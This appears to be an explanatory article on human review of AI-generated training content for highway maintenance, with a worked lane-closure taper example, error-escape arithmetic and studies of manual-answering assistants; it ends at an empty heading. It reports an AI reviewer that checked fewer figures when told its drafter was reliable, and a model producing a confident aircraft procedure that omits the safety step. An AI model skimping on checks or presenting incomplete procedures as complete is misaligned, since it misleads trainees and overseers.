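# Human review of AI-generated training content in safety-critical work such as infrastructure maintenance

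## What is being checked, by whom, and how a training error becomes an accident

In human review of AI-generated training content, a qualified person checks material that a language model has written for people learning a job. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the words before it. Training content is anything a trainee learns from, including lessons, quiz questions, procedures, feedback, and chatbot answers. Review matters most in work where a wrong instruction can get someone hurt, such as closing a highway lane for repairs.

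State departments of transportation (DOTs), which run the state highways in the US, have good reasons to want such tools. In most of them, a significant share of the staff could retire, according to *Knowledge Management at State Departments of Transportation*, a research plan from the Transportation Research Board (TRB), and what those people know may leave with them. The written guidance runs to hundreds of documents, including a national traffic-control manual whose part on roadworks begins on page 765. Staff at WYDOT, Wyoming's department, complained in a survey and interviews that training new hires takes up time and that the department's resources are disorganized. *Developing an AI Assistant for Knowledge Management and Workforce Training* (Amaram, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes steep learning curves for new maintenance and construction staff, and cites surveys in which employees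 spend up to a fifth of the working week looking things up or asking colleagues.

Some agencies already use language models for this. Idaho Transportation Department's *Construction & Materials Streamlines Support Through AI* describes a chatbot that answers employees' questions from the department's manuals and links to the originals. Government Technology quotes an official whose transport chatbot has hundreds of users a week and shows the source document in a side panel. Several other DOTs are running pilots, according to TRB's project record *Advancing AI Applications for Knowledge Discovery, Capture, And Delivery at State DOTs*. The record lists training and onboarding new staff among the uses, and governance and data quality among the unsolved problems.

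### The recommendation and its two kinds of check

Amaram and colleagues also recommend human review. They write that even a small mistake in training can have serious consequences in high-risk fields, so successful projects keep human experts involved, with generated answers and training content "validated against authoritative sources or reviewed by instructors", especially in the first phases of deployment. The advice is sensible, but it appears in the paper's literature review without a citation, and the paper names no project that succeeded this way. The experiment that follows tests how well a system finds documents, not how well anyone checks its answers.

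Checking a lesson against an authoritative source has little in common with reviewing it by expert judgment. An authoritative source is the current approved document that governs the work, such as a manual, standard, regulation or site procedure. A careful person can compare the lesson with the relevant page without long experience of the work, and can show afterwards exactly what the comparison rested on. But the comparison is useless if the document is out of date or governs a different situation, and it can't help where the document doesn't address the point. Expert judgment covers that gap. A reviewer, usually an instructor or someone experienced in the work, reads the lesson and asks whether a competent crew would do the job this way. The reviewer may notice that the lesson doesn't mention the driveway just past the cones, but may also rely on memory and approve a figure because it looks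 about right.

When material is checked matters as much as how. Prepared material is written before the course, so an agency can hold it back until someone has checked it. A live answer is generated when a trainee asks a question, and it usually reaches the trainee before any other person has seen it. Instructors can read a sample of live answers afterwards, or the system can show its source and leave the checking to the reader. A source link makes checking possible, but somebody still has to follow it and understand what is there, so Idaho's department overstates the case when it writes that its links to the original documents ensure accuracy. The Utah Department of Transportation's *Responsible Use of AI Tools and Data* (2025) states that AI never replaces employees' own decision-making or accountability. This rule is workable for an experienced engineer, but a trainee in the second week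 asks the system because they have little judgment of their own to rely on.

### How generated text goes wrong

For a given question and any supporting passages, together the context c, a language model assigns a probability to a whole response r by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces:

P(r | c) = P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | r₁, c) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂, c) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next piece of text given everything before it, and none measures whether the finished sentence is true. The method works well much of the time because true sentences are often probable. When it fails, the errors read as fluently as the rest of the text. The model can invent a clause number, for example, or give a torque value for a bolt that does not exist. Such fabricated content is usually called hallucination.

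Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the common remedy. The system searches a document collection for passages close in meaning to the question, and the language model is given them to base its answer on. A reviewer can then check the answer against those passages. RAG does not guarantee that the search found the right passage, or that the passage applies to the trainee's situation.

Omissions are harder to see because a needed step, warning or condition can be missing while everything on the page is correct. A reader who checks the text line by line will find nothing wrong. Rick Tobin's main complaint in *The New Training Gap Safety Leaders Aren’t Watching* (2026), published in the workplace-safety trade press, is that generated courses can look complete while lacking the hazards and procedures of the actual site. His article is an opinion piece, but in a survey by the company Tradesafe,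 36% of workers reported having come across AI-written safety documents with outdated, vague, incorrect or missing content, according to EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026).

Models can also err by adding content. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that several openly available models, trained on Wisconsin's past plans for managing traffic around roadworks, tended to propose more traffic measures than the engineers' own plans contained. These were working plans, so the result applies to lessons only by analogy. The study's account of ordinary review is more directly useful. Senior engineers in Wisconsin already review junior engineers' drafts in several rounds that can take days or weeks, and the number of projects is growing. A tool that speeds up drafting gives the same senior engineers more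 to review.

Reviewers are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Even a diligent reviewer who has read forty correct pages has some reason to expect the forty-first to be correct too, and so reads it less carefully.

### A worked example: the merging taper

When a road crew closes a lane, it sets out a slanting row of cones or drums, called a taper, to move traffic out of that lane before the work begins. *Types of Taper*, a safety handout from Cal State East Bay, explains the two kinds that matter here. In a merging taper, a lane ends and its traffic must join the next one. In a shifting taper, the lanes bend sideways but their number stays the same.

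The rule for their length is in the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes. FHWA's *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), the manual's part on roadworks, has this formula for speeds of 45 mph or more:

L = W × S

The taper length L, in feet, depends on the sideways offset W in feet and the speed S in mph. At 40 mph or less, L = W × S² / 60. A merging taper should be at least L long, and a shifting taper about half of L. At 55 mph, L = W × S, so closing a 12-foot lane takes a merging taper of at least 12 × 55 = 660 feet.

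Suppose a generated lesson on lane closures applies the shifting rule to the same job and tells trainees to use half of L, correctly calculated as 330 feet. The sentence reads as well as the right one, and the half-L rule does exist, a few lines below the merging rule in the same section of the manual. A reviewer who searches for 330 feet will find it in approved documents, but for other kinds of taper. Salt Lake City's *Half Road Closure on Multi-Lane Roadway* prints 660 and 330 side by side in its row for 55 mph, the first under "merging" and the second under "shifting". The Maryland State Highway Administration uses 330 feet as its normal minimum for shoulder tapers on expressways and freeways.

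A car at 55 mph covers about 81 feet a second, so a 660-foot taper gives a driver in the closing lane about eight seconds from the first cone to the last, and a 330-foot taper gives about four. Iowa DOT explains that vehicles traveling side by side need this distance to adjust their speeds and form a single line before the taper ends. For comparison, FHWA lists 495 feet as the stopping sight distance at 55 mph. Signs warn drivers well ahead of the cones, so a short taper won't necessarily cause a crash, but it halves the distance drivers have to merge.

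A lesson on the same formula can also mislead by omission. FHWA lets S stand for the posted limit, the anticipated operating speed, or the speed that 85% of drivers kept to or below at off-peak times before the work started. On a road with a 55 mph limit where 85% of drivers kept to 65 mph or below, using the 65 mph figure gives a taper of 780 feet. A lesson that mentions only the posted limit contains no false statement, but its readers may not know to check how fast traffic actually moves.

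The 660-foot figure is still current, although the text quoted above dates from December 2023 and FHWA has since revised the manual. FHWA's *Previous Editions of the MUTCD* gives the current version as the 11th Edition with Revision 1, dated December 2025 and effective March 5, 2026. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists no change to the taper section or its two tables; the only entry for that chapter adds a missing period under a table of sign spacings. The figure is "Guidance", FHWA's label for recommended practice, which leaves room for engineering judgment, so a quiz that called it an absolute requirement would contain a small error.

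A reviewer also has to check state and local versions of the national manual. California's transportation department, Caltrans (2026), notes that states have two years from the effective date to adopt the revision, so until March 2028 the edition in force may depend on where the trainee works. Local versions also differ in substance. The State of Delaware's *Delaware Administrative Code* sets the shifting taper at anything from half of L to the full length. In that same row for 55 mph, Salt Lake City's sheet lists a buffer of 335 feet between the taper and the workers, while the national table lists 495. The city has broken no rule, because the buffer is optional and agencies can choose whether to use the national figure. But a RAG system that retrieved the city's sheet and copied it accurately would give a trainee elsewhere a buffer 160 feet shorter than the national table's.

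### From the lesson to the work zone

The 330-foot lesson is invented, but it is easy to trace how its error would reach the road. An instructor asks a model for a module on lane closures. The reviewer is the first person who can catch the error, by redoing the calculation using the manual's merging rule. Reading the module for sense will probably not catch it. An error that gets past review and reaches a trainee is an escaped error. Other people then have to catch it, and most of them do not know that they are checking a machine's work.

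The course instructor may catch the error while teaching, especially one who has laid tapers and notices that 330 feet looks short on the ground. The next check is the test, but a written quiz is a weak one because a trainee who has learned the wrong rule will answer with confidence, and will pass if the model also wrote the answer key. Tobin points out more generally that quiz scores do not prove anyone can do the job safely. A practical test with real cones in a yard is better, provided the examiner measures the taper against the manual rather than a checklist from the same generated module.

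On the job, the site's procedures and the supervisor can catch a training error. FHWA recommends that everyone responsible understand a traffic-control plan before the crew occupies the site, and that a knowledgeable official approve any change to it. If the plan gives the length as 660 feet, it immediately contradicts the new worker's figure of 330. But FHWA also allows plans that refer to a typical drawing, where the length can appear as the letter L. Someone on the crew, possibly the person who took the course, then has to calculate it.

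FHWA further recommends that a trained person check the devices against the plan, with authority to halt work until the fault is fixed. Delaware's rules give that person a quick method. The gap between devices in a taper, in feet, should be no more than the speed limit in mph. Since L is W times S, and the gap is at most S, a full merging taper has at least W gaps: 12 for a 12-foot lane, at 55 mph or at 65. That means 13 cones. A 330-foot taper at the same spacing has seven, and a supervisor can count to seven from the cab of a truck. (If the crew has set the cones closer together the count proves nothing, and someone has to measure.)

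If nobody counts, drivers encounter the taper as it was built. A driver in the closing lane with a truck alongside has four seconds to speed up or drop back. A driver who does neither may brake hard, force a way in, or go through the cones toward the workers behind them. FHWA's test of whether a taper is long enough is to watch drivers once the controls are in place, so a crew that does this has one more chance to notice the error. In light traffic, the crew may see no problem and build the next taper the same way. Work-zone crashes in the United States killed 899 people and injured about 39,000 in 2023, according to national clearinghouse figures cited by Sheng and colleagues, but those figures do not show how many of the crashes began with bad training.

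When one worker misremembers the rule and lays a short taper, a colleague who learned the correct figure, 660, is likely to object. When the lesson itself is wrong, everyone who took the course has the same wrong figure, and agreement in the crew feels like confirmation. The barriers also stop being independent of one another. FHWA wants only trained people to supervise the placement of devices, but the supervisor may have been trained with this same module. The person most likely to object is a veteran who learned the job before the module existed, and agencies are losing their veterans. A Caltrans review of generative AI for state DOTs warns of a similar problem, listing weaker institutional knowledge among the risks of relying too heavily on automated systems.

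An agency can correct shared material in one place, though it must then find everyone who learned from the old version. Mistakes in live answers are harder to correct. Two trainees who phrase the same question differently may get 660 and 330, so the mistake may reach only one of them. Unless the agency keeps a record of the answers, it has no text to correct and cannot tell which trainee to call back.

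## How much a check can reduce the risk: the arithmetic of review

Mistakes in live answers are hard to correct, so an agency might write answers to 1,000 common questions in advance and have someone check them all before any trainee sees them. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a reviewer who finds and corrects one third of those 20 errors leaves about 13 wrong answers.

The general formula takes one step. An answer becomes an escaped error if the model got it wrong, which has probability p, and the reviewer then missed it. The detection rate d is the share of errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, so the chance of a miss is 1 − d. Over N answers:

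expected escaped errors = N × p × (1 − d)

Here that is 1,000 × 0.02 × 2/3 = 13.3. The average holds even if the errors cluster in a few difficult topics, though the actual count will then vary more. The formula leaves out mistakes that reviewers add, for instance by "correcting" a figure that was right.

On paper, a better model helps as much as a better reviewer. Halve p, and about 7 errors escape instead of 13. But that is only true if the reviewer goes on checking as carefully as before. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same product for office work done with AI, and treats detection as something a reviewer buys with time. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, and the reviewer looks steadily for V minutes, then

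d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is five minutes, an illustrative value, a reviewer needs about two minutes per answer to find one third of the errors, five and a half to find two thirds, and eleven and a half to find 90%. For 1,000 answers, that is roughly 34, 92 and 192 hours. The curve is too optimistic in one respect, because it implies that a reviewer with enough time will find any error. A reviewer who has never heard of a rule can spend hours on an answer without noticing that the rule is missing.

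Reviewers check less when they expect fewer errors. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who sensibly weighs checking time against the harm from errors spends less time as the system improves, and the rate of errors that escape review stays the same until the system is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. A reviewer who overrates the system checks too little and lets more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that compared drafts with company filings. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts. It let none through when told the true rate. The experiment involved no people, but automation bias would push a human reviewer the same way. An agency that halves its model's error rate may therefore not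 halve the number of errors that escape review.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second reviewer who works independently and also finds one third of the errors would leave about 9 of the remaining 13 (20 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8.9). At that rate, it would take eight reviewers to bring the expected number of errors below one. No agency will pay for eight, and the calculation is also too optimistic.

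Two reviewers are independent if one missing an error makes the other no more or less likely to miss it. Suppose instead that neither reviewer can see half of the 20 errors, and that each finds two thirds of the other ten. Each still finds one third of the total, so testing them separately would not reveal the shared blind spot. Together they leave the ten errors neither can see plus 10 × 1/3 × 1/3 of the others, or about 11. The second reviewer removes about two errors, whereas an independent reviewer would remove about four in the same number of hours. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would still leave at least ten errors.

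This happens even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Let m be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error. Some errors are harder to spot than others, so m varies. For two equally skilled reviewers working apart, the chance that both miss an error picked at random is the average of m², and

average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

In the example, m is 1 for half the errors and 1/3 for the other half. The square of its mean (4/9) plus its variance (1/9) is 5/9, and 5/9 of 20 is 11.1. The variance is zero only when every error is equally hard to see, so putting two reviewers in separate rooms helps but doesn't make their misses independent.

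In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers wrote the same program separately, and their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They ran 48 programs, written by various AI coding agents in three programming languages, on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification that all the agents had used. Even so, grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In training, the manual serves as the specification, and two reviewers can easily make the same mistake with its neighboring taper rules.

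Nuclear engineers have a formula for dependence of this kind. A 1983 handbook for estimating operator error, known as THERP, sets five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as a single equation. Applied to reviewers, it reads:

chance that the second misses what the first missed = a + (1 − a) × k

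Here k is the chance of a miss if the two are independent, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. With k at 2/3 and 20 errors to begin with, the levels give these results:

| Level of dependence | a | Errors left after two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8.9 |
| Low | 1/20 | 9.1 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 9.5 |
| High | 1/2 | 11.1 |
| Complete | 1 | 13.3 |

The pair with the shared blind spot is rated "high". The decimal values are less reliable than they look, though. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values of a, and that engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Their own preliminary estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 trials for each pair. Each pair consisted of successive actions by one person, so an agency can't use these estimates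 to decide which row its two instructors belong in.

### What makes misses coincide

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes models that judge how dependent two actions are by what they have in common. For two reviewers of training content, the obvious common factor is the source they check against. If both compare a lesson with the same superseded copy of the manual, both will approve an outdated figure, and each will be able to cite a page that supports it.

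Reviewers may also share a gap in knowledge. Two instructors who have only worked on roads where traffic keeps to the limit may both pass a lesson that mentions the posted speed and nothing else. Using an AI system as the second reviewer may not solve this, because AI systems have common gaps too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, so better models may not fix the problem.

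Combining AI reviewers can still help a good deal. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and all the systems pooled caught 93. But the systems tended to miss the same errors. If the eleven systems in the results had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Seven errors got past every system, and all seven were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the effort needed to sort through the extra comments is unknown.

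A reviewer may also rely on the other's signature. Hospitals have the best evidence on this, because many require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes what observers saw in a children's hospital. Of 3,563 doses for which the rules demanded a double-check, 36 got an independent one. For 3,296 doses the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Where the rules required double-checking, it had no significant association with fewer errors, although a check took 6.4 minutes on average. Where nurses chose to double-check without being obliged to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. (The study was observational, so those doses may have differed in other ways.)

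*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that it can become unclear which of two checkers is responsible, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. Both problems seem likely in a maintenance department, where a new instructor may countersign the work of the person who trained them. The wider evidence on double-checking by nurses is mixed. Of three good-quality studies in the systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, one found a significant reduction in errors, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check.

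When choosing a second check, an agency should consider how it differs from the first as well as how good it is. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this argument about layers of AI safety techniques, and it carries over easily to reviewing training content. A technician who recalculates every number from the current manual might find only a quarter of the errors. If the technician's misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, 10 of the 20 errors remain, compared with 11 for the reviewer who finds more errors overall but shares the first reviewer's blind spot.

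### What a clean sample proves

An agency that can't afford to check everything may check a sample and, if it finds no errors, trust the rest. Suppose a reviewer checks n answers drawn at random and all are correct. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which that chance is still at least 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

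For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without complications.

Under this rule, a small sample with no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. A hundred clean answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 3%, which is worse than the 2% in the worked example. A system with that 2% rate will produce a clean sample of 100 about 13% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks.

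All this supposes a reviewer who never misses anything. With detection rate d, an answer shows up as wrong with probability p × d, so the bound applies to that product, and the bound on p itself becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n × d)

A reviewer who finds one third of the errors needs 9,000 clean checks to support a claim that a perfect reviewer could support with 3,000. The agency also has to know d, the share of errors its reviewer finds. If it believes the share is two thirds when it is really one third, its bound on the error rate will be half what it should be. For a type of error the reviewer cannot see, d is zero, and no number of clean checks can limit how common that error might be. The seven omissions in Litvak's test were of this type for every system tested.

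The sample must also resemble what trainees will get. Staff who test a chatbot with tidy questions learn little about how it handles a trainee's muddled ones, and 3,000 rewordings of the same 50 questions amount to far fewer than 3,000 separate checks. A new model or a new edition of the manual can change the error rate, so old results may no longer apply. A single error among the 3,000 raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1 in 630. An agency that wants a run of clean checks before it opens a system to more trainees therefore needs a large number of them.

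### From escaped errors to harm

An escaped error does no damage until somebody acts on it and nobody stops them. To get from errors to harm, the count needs several more factors:

expected harm = escaped errors × people who see each one × chance that a person acts on it × chance that later barriers fail × severity

Each probability in the calculation must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose, for illustration, that one trainee in ten acts on a wrong figure and that later barriers fail one time in 50. Thirteen wrong live answers, each seen by one trainee, lead to 13 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.026 expected accidents. One wrong figure in a lesson that 200 trainees take leads to 200 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.4, about fifteen times as many from a single error. The true gap is probably wider, because the barriers are weaker when the supervisor took the same course.

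An average error rate misleads most when errors differ in severity. If 19 of the 20 errors are wrong clause numbers and the other is the half-length taper, a reviewer who corrects only the clause numbers has a detection rate of 95%. That reviewer protects the crew far less than one who catches only the taper, whose detection rate is 5%. The formula works only if the agency applies it separately to each class of error, using that class's p, d and severity, and then adds up the results.

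Sampling is least effective at catching rare, severe errors, which matter most. If one answer in 10,000 contains a severe error, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none. Over 50,000 answers, trainees would still receive about five severe errors.

In Lijo's model, checking is no longer worth the time once the error rate falls below about κ / (c − R), where c is the time lost to an escaped error and R the time needed to repair one that the reviewer finds, both in minutes. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 0.85%. If an escaped error takes up 1,000 hours instead of ten, the threshold drops to about 1 in 12,000, and a perfect reviewer would have to check some 36,000 items without finding an error to show that a system is that good. Few agencies would want to express an injury in working hours, but the threshold still falls as the harm grows. Where an error could kill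 someone, a clean sample of any practical size is a poor reason to stop checking every item.

### Layered defences

The British psychologist James Reason did much to popularize the idea that several imperfect barriers stand between a mistake and an accident. In *Human error* (2000), he compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which may lie dormant for years after a decision made far from the scene. Reason listed procedure writers among the people whose decisions create these conditions. A wrong lesson fits the description of a latent condition well, because it does no harm until a crew that learned from it has to close a lane.

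Critics of Reason's model say it is too static, too vague to apply, or both. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reviews their objections. Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker find the model too linear for organizations whose parts affect one another. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, says it assumes the barriers are independent. Others say it gives no guidance on what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace. In a survey of health professionals who used the model, only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that Reason never meant it as a testable scientific model, and that it is valuable because it gives people with different expertise a shared picture.

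Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends Reason's model and argues that Leveson misread it as a row of dominoes in which each failure causes the next. Hopkins concedes that real barriers are often not fully independent, but says this is not a fault of the model. That may be fair to Reason, but multiplying the barriers' failure rates gives the chance that they all fail only if they are independent. If four independent barriers each fail one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If there is also a 1% chance of something that defeats all four at once, such as a wrong lesson that the crew, the supervisor and the examiner all learned from, the chance rises to about one in 100. Nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from the shared cause, so a fifth barrier with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

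### Which inputs are known

An agency can count its answers and, if it keeps proper records, the trainees who see each one. Experts have measured p by auditing AI-written teaching material, and experimenters have measured d by giving reviewers texts with known errors, mostly outside infrastructure work. The 2% and the one third used here are assumptions, as is the share of errors that neither reviewer can see, because the evidence on dependence between reviewers comes from studies of nurses, reactor simulators and software.

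The chance that a trainee acts on a wrong answer and the chance that later barriers fail are guesses. Site inspections could improve the second estimate if inspectors recorded how often they found a taper too short and whether anyone had already noticed. Severity is partly a matter of judgment.

If two of these guesses could each be ten times too high or too low, the answer spans a factor of 10,000. Using a cautious upper limit for every guess doesn't solve this, because multiplying the limits compounds the caution. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this problem when combining bounds from the 3/n rule. The formula is more useful for comparing two ways of reviewing the same content, because the guesses about trainees and barriers are the same for both and cancel. A second reviewer who reduces the error count from 13.3 to 11.1 cuts the expected harm by a sixth,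 whatever those guesses are, if the errors removed are as dangerous as those that remain.

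## Studies of assistants that answer from manuals

Estimating the error rate p of live answers requires comparing a sample of them with the documents that govern the work. Few studies of assistants for maintenance staff do this. Most measure whether the system finds the right page, which is easier to score but does not show whether the language model's answer reflects that page correctly.

### From question to answer

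Nearly all of these assistants use RAG, and the one that Amaram and colleagues built for state DOTs follows the usual four stages. Software first cuts every document into pieces called chunks, in this case 1,200 characters or about 200 words long. An embedding model, which is a small neural network, then turns each chunk into a list of 384 numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. When a trainee types a question, the embedding model converts that too, and the software scores each chunk by

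similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

where q and c are the lists for the question and the chunk, treated as vectors. The score depends only on the angle between them and reaches its maximum of 1 when they point the same way. In the last stage, the system passes the best-scoring chunks to a language model along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

A high score suggests that a chunk is about the same subject as the question, but the chunk may not contain the answer. The rules for merging and shifting tapers, for instance, could score almost equally well on a question about either. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *CAMB*, tested eight embedding models on civil aviation maintenance and found that they favored similar meaning and were less accurate at retrieving facts. Amaram and colleagues mention a minimum score in their description of the method, but with the settings they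 list, the search always returns its top results, however low their scores. The model therefore receives several passages even when the documents can't answer the question.

Two adjustments seem to improve retrieval. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026) found the right passage more often by combining similarity search with keyword search than by using similarity search alone. In *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge*, Lian (2025) reports better retrieval when each chunk includes its section heading, which may be the only place where a rule's scope appears.

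### Where answers go wrong

*Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. The assistant embeds each page as an image and passes the five best matches to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. It failed on a test question about how to remove a VHF radio antenna. The procedure is on page 337 of the file, but the search missed that page. The five pages it returned included page 338, which has only a diagram of the antenna. GPT-4.1 produced a plausible procedure from the drawings but left out the manual's first step, setting the master switch to off.

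A search can also find the start of a procedure and miss the rest. In the same manual, the instructions for installing an avionics unit start on page 333, stop for two figures, and resume on page 336 with a caution. The system found page 333 but missed the caution because it treats every page as a separate document. Ha and Islam (2026), in *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, found the same problem with an engine manual. When asked how to remove a cylinder, their assistant retrieved only part of the procedure but listed every hand tool needed. A reader could easily take the complete tool list as a sign that the instructions were complete too.

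Figures are harder to find than text because they contain few words to match. The Cessna system had the right page among its top five results for every question about specifications, but for only 84% of questions about diagrams. The manual's numbering makes this worse, since the text refers readers to "Figure 201" and every chapter has one. Amaram and colleagues try to solve the problem by having a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describe each figure in words that the search can match. One of the two descriptions they print mentions a pie chart with five segments but covers only four, which add up to 97%. That chart shows an opinion poll, but the same mistake in a load table could leave out a limit.

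The search may also return outdated passages. The DOT collection runs from the 1990s to 2024, and many of the test questions are about what road treatments cost and how long they last. A price from the 1990s is highly relevant to such a question but too old to answer it. The similarity formula doesn't include dates, so the agency has to remove or label superseded documents. It also has to embed each new edition before the assistant can use it.

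Finally, the model can misread the right document. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a complete troubleshooting flowchart in the prompt, so they didn't have to search for it. Even when the flowchart covered what the operator had reported, the models named the correct next step only 70% to 85% of the time.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A check against the source has to catch all of these failures, so looking up the main figure isn't enough. It takes four steps:

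1. Split the answer into claims small enough to be true or false on their own. The order of two actions counts as a claim.
2. Find the passage that supports each claim, in the approved document itself.
3. Confirm that the document is the current edition and that the passage applies to this equipment, site and task.
4. Read the whole section of the source, including its figures and any continuation, and list every step, warning or condition that the answer lacks.

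Applied to the antenna answer, the check gives this result:

| Generated answer | Manual | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of power | Step 1: set the master switch to off | Missing step |
| Step 1: disconnect the coaxial cable | Step 3: pull the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect the cable | Wrong order |
| Step 2: remove the screws and washers | Step 2: remove the four screws and washers | Supported |
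| Step 3: lift off the antenna | Step 3: pull the antenna away | Supported |
| Steps 4 and 5: remove any gasket and look for leftover hardware | No such steps | Unsupported |

The first three steps of the check start from the answer and work back to the source. They reveal the wrong order and the unsupported additions, but not the missing master switch, because the answer contains no claim about it. Only the fourth step, which starts from the source, reveals that omission.

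The second step requires the document itself because an assistant may display the wrong passages. A reviewer who compared the antenna answer with the five retrieved pages would find a drawing of the parts but no written procedure that contradicted the answer. Idaho's links and similar source panels make checking faster when the search has found the right pages, but they direct the reader to the page that caused the error when it has not.

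The third step matters even when the answer is perfect. The Cessna manual covers the 1996 and later series, so its procedures may not apply to an older Cessna 172. Road agencies face the same problem because some states use their own versions of the national manual.

The check is slow, and someone has to recognize where the relevant section begins and ends. A language model could do some of the comparing, but it may miss the same things the first model missed.

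### What the DOT study measured

Amaram and colleagues built a system that checks its answers automatically. It divides the work among several "agents", which are language-model calls with different instructions. One retrieves passages, one writes the answer, and an evaluator checks whether the answer is satisfactory. If it isn't, another agent rewords the question and the system searches again, up to a fixed number of times.

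At one point the paper describes the evaluator as assessing accuracy, but the evaluator's printed instructions list only three criteria: clarity (whether the response is beginner-friendly), relevance (whether it addresses the question), and completeness (whether it includes background and follow-up questions). An answer to a question about curing time could meet all three and still give the wrong time. The agent that writes the answers has stricter instructions to use only the retrieved text, cite it, and state when the information is insufficient, but no later stage checks whether it has followed them.

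The researchers tested the system on 521 documents about pavement, from more than 20 states as well as national and international bodies, with 100 questions. They report two measures:

Precision@3 = relevant documents in the top three / 3

Recall@3 = relevant documents in the top three / all relevant documents

Precision@3 was close to 1.0 and Recall@3 was 94.4%. The comparison system searched once and did not reword the question. It used the same documents, embedding model and language model, but its Recall@5 was 58%, so it missed many relevant documents even with five results.

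Calculating recall requires knowing how many relevant documents exist, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers established that total. They had Qwen3-4B, the small model that also writes the answers, label every retrieved document as relevant or not, and then reviewed the labels by hand. The paper doesn't mention anyone searching the rest of the collection for relevant documents.

The two scores suggest that nobody did. If precision was exactly 1.0, all three top results were relevant for every question. Recall for a question with R relevant documents is then 3/R, which is 100% if R is three and at most 75% if R is larger. With an average recall of 94.4%, at most 22 questions could have more than three relevant documents, because each of those lowers the total by at least 25 points. At least 78 questions would then have exactly three relevant documents in the whole collection. One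 of the questions is how long a chip seal, a common surface treatment, lasts. It is hard to believe that so few of the 521 pavement documents are relevant to it.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted relevant documents only among those the system had already retrieved. If so, documents the search never found would not count as misses, and the 94.4% would describe how well the system ranks its own results. The comparison with 58% would also be doubtful if each system's total of relevant documents came from its own results. Rewording a failed search probably helps, but these figures can't show by how much. In a better test, pavement engineers would take a sample of the questions, search the collection by other means, and count the relevant documents the assistant missed.

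The larger gap is that both measures cover only retrieval. The researchers write that they compared the system's responses with verified answers, but they don't report what share were correct. No instructors or trainees took part. The study gives an agency some reason to try the design but doesn't provide an estimate of p.

### Tests on railway and aircraft documents

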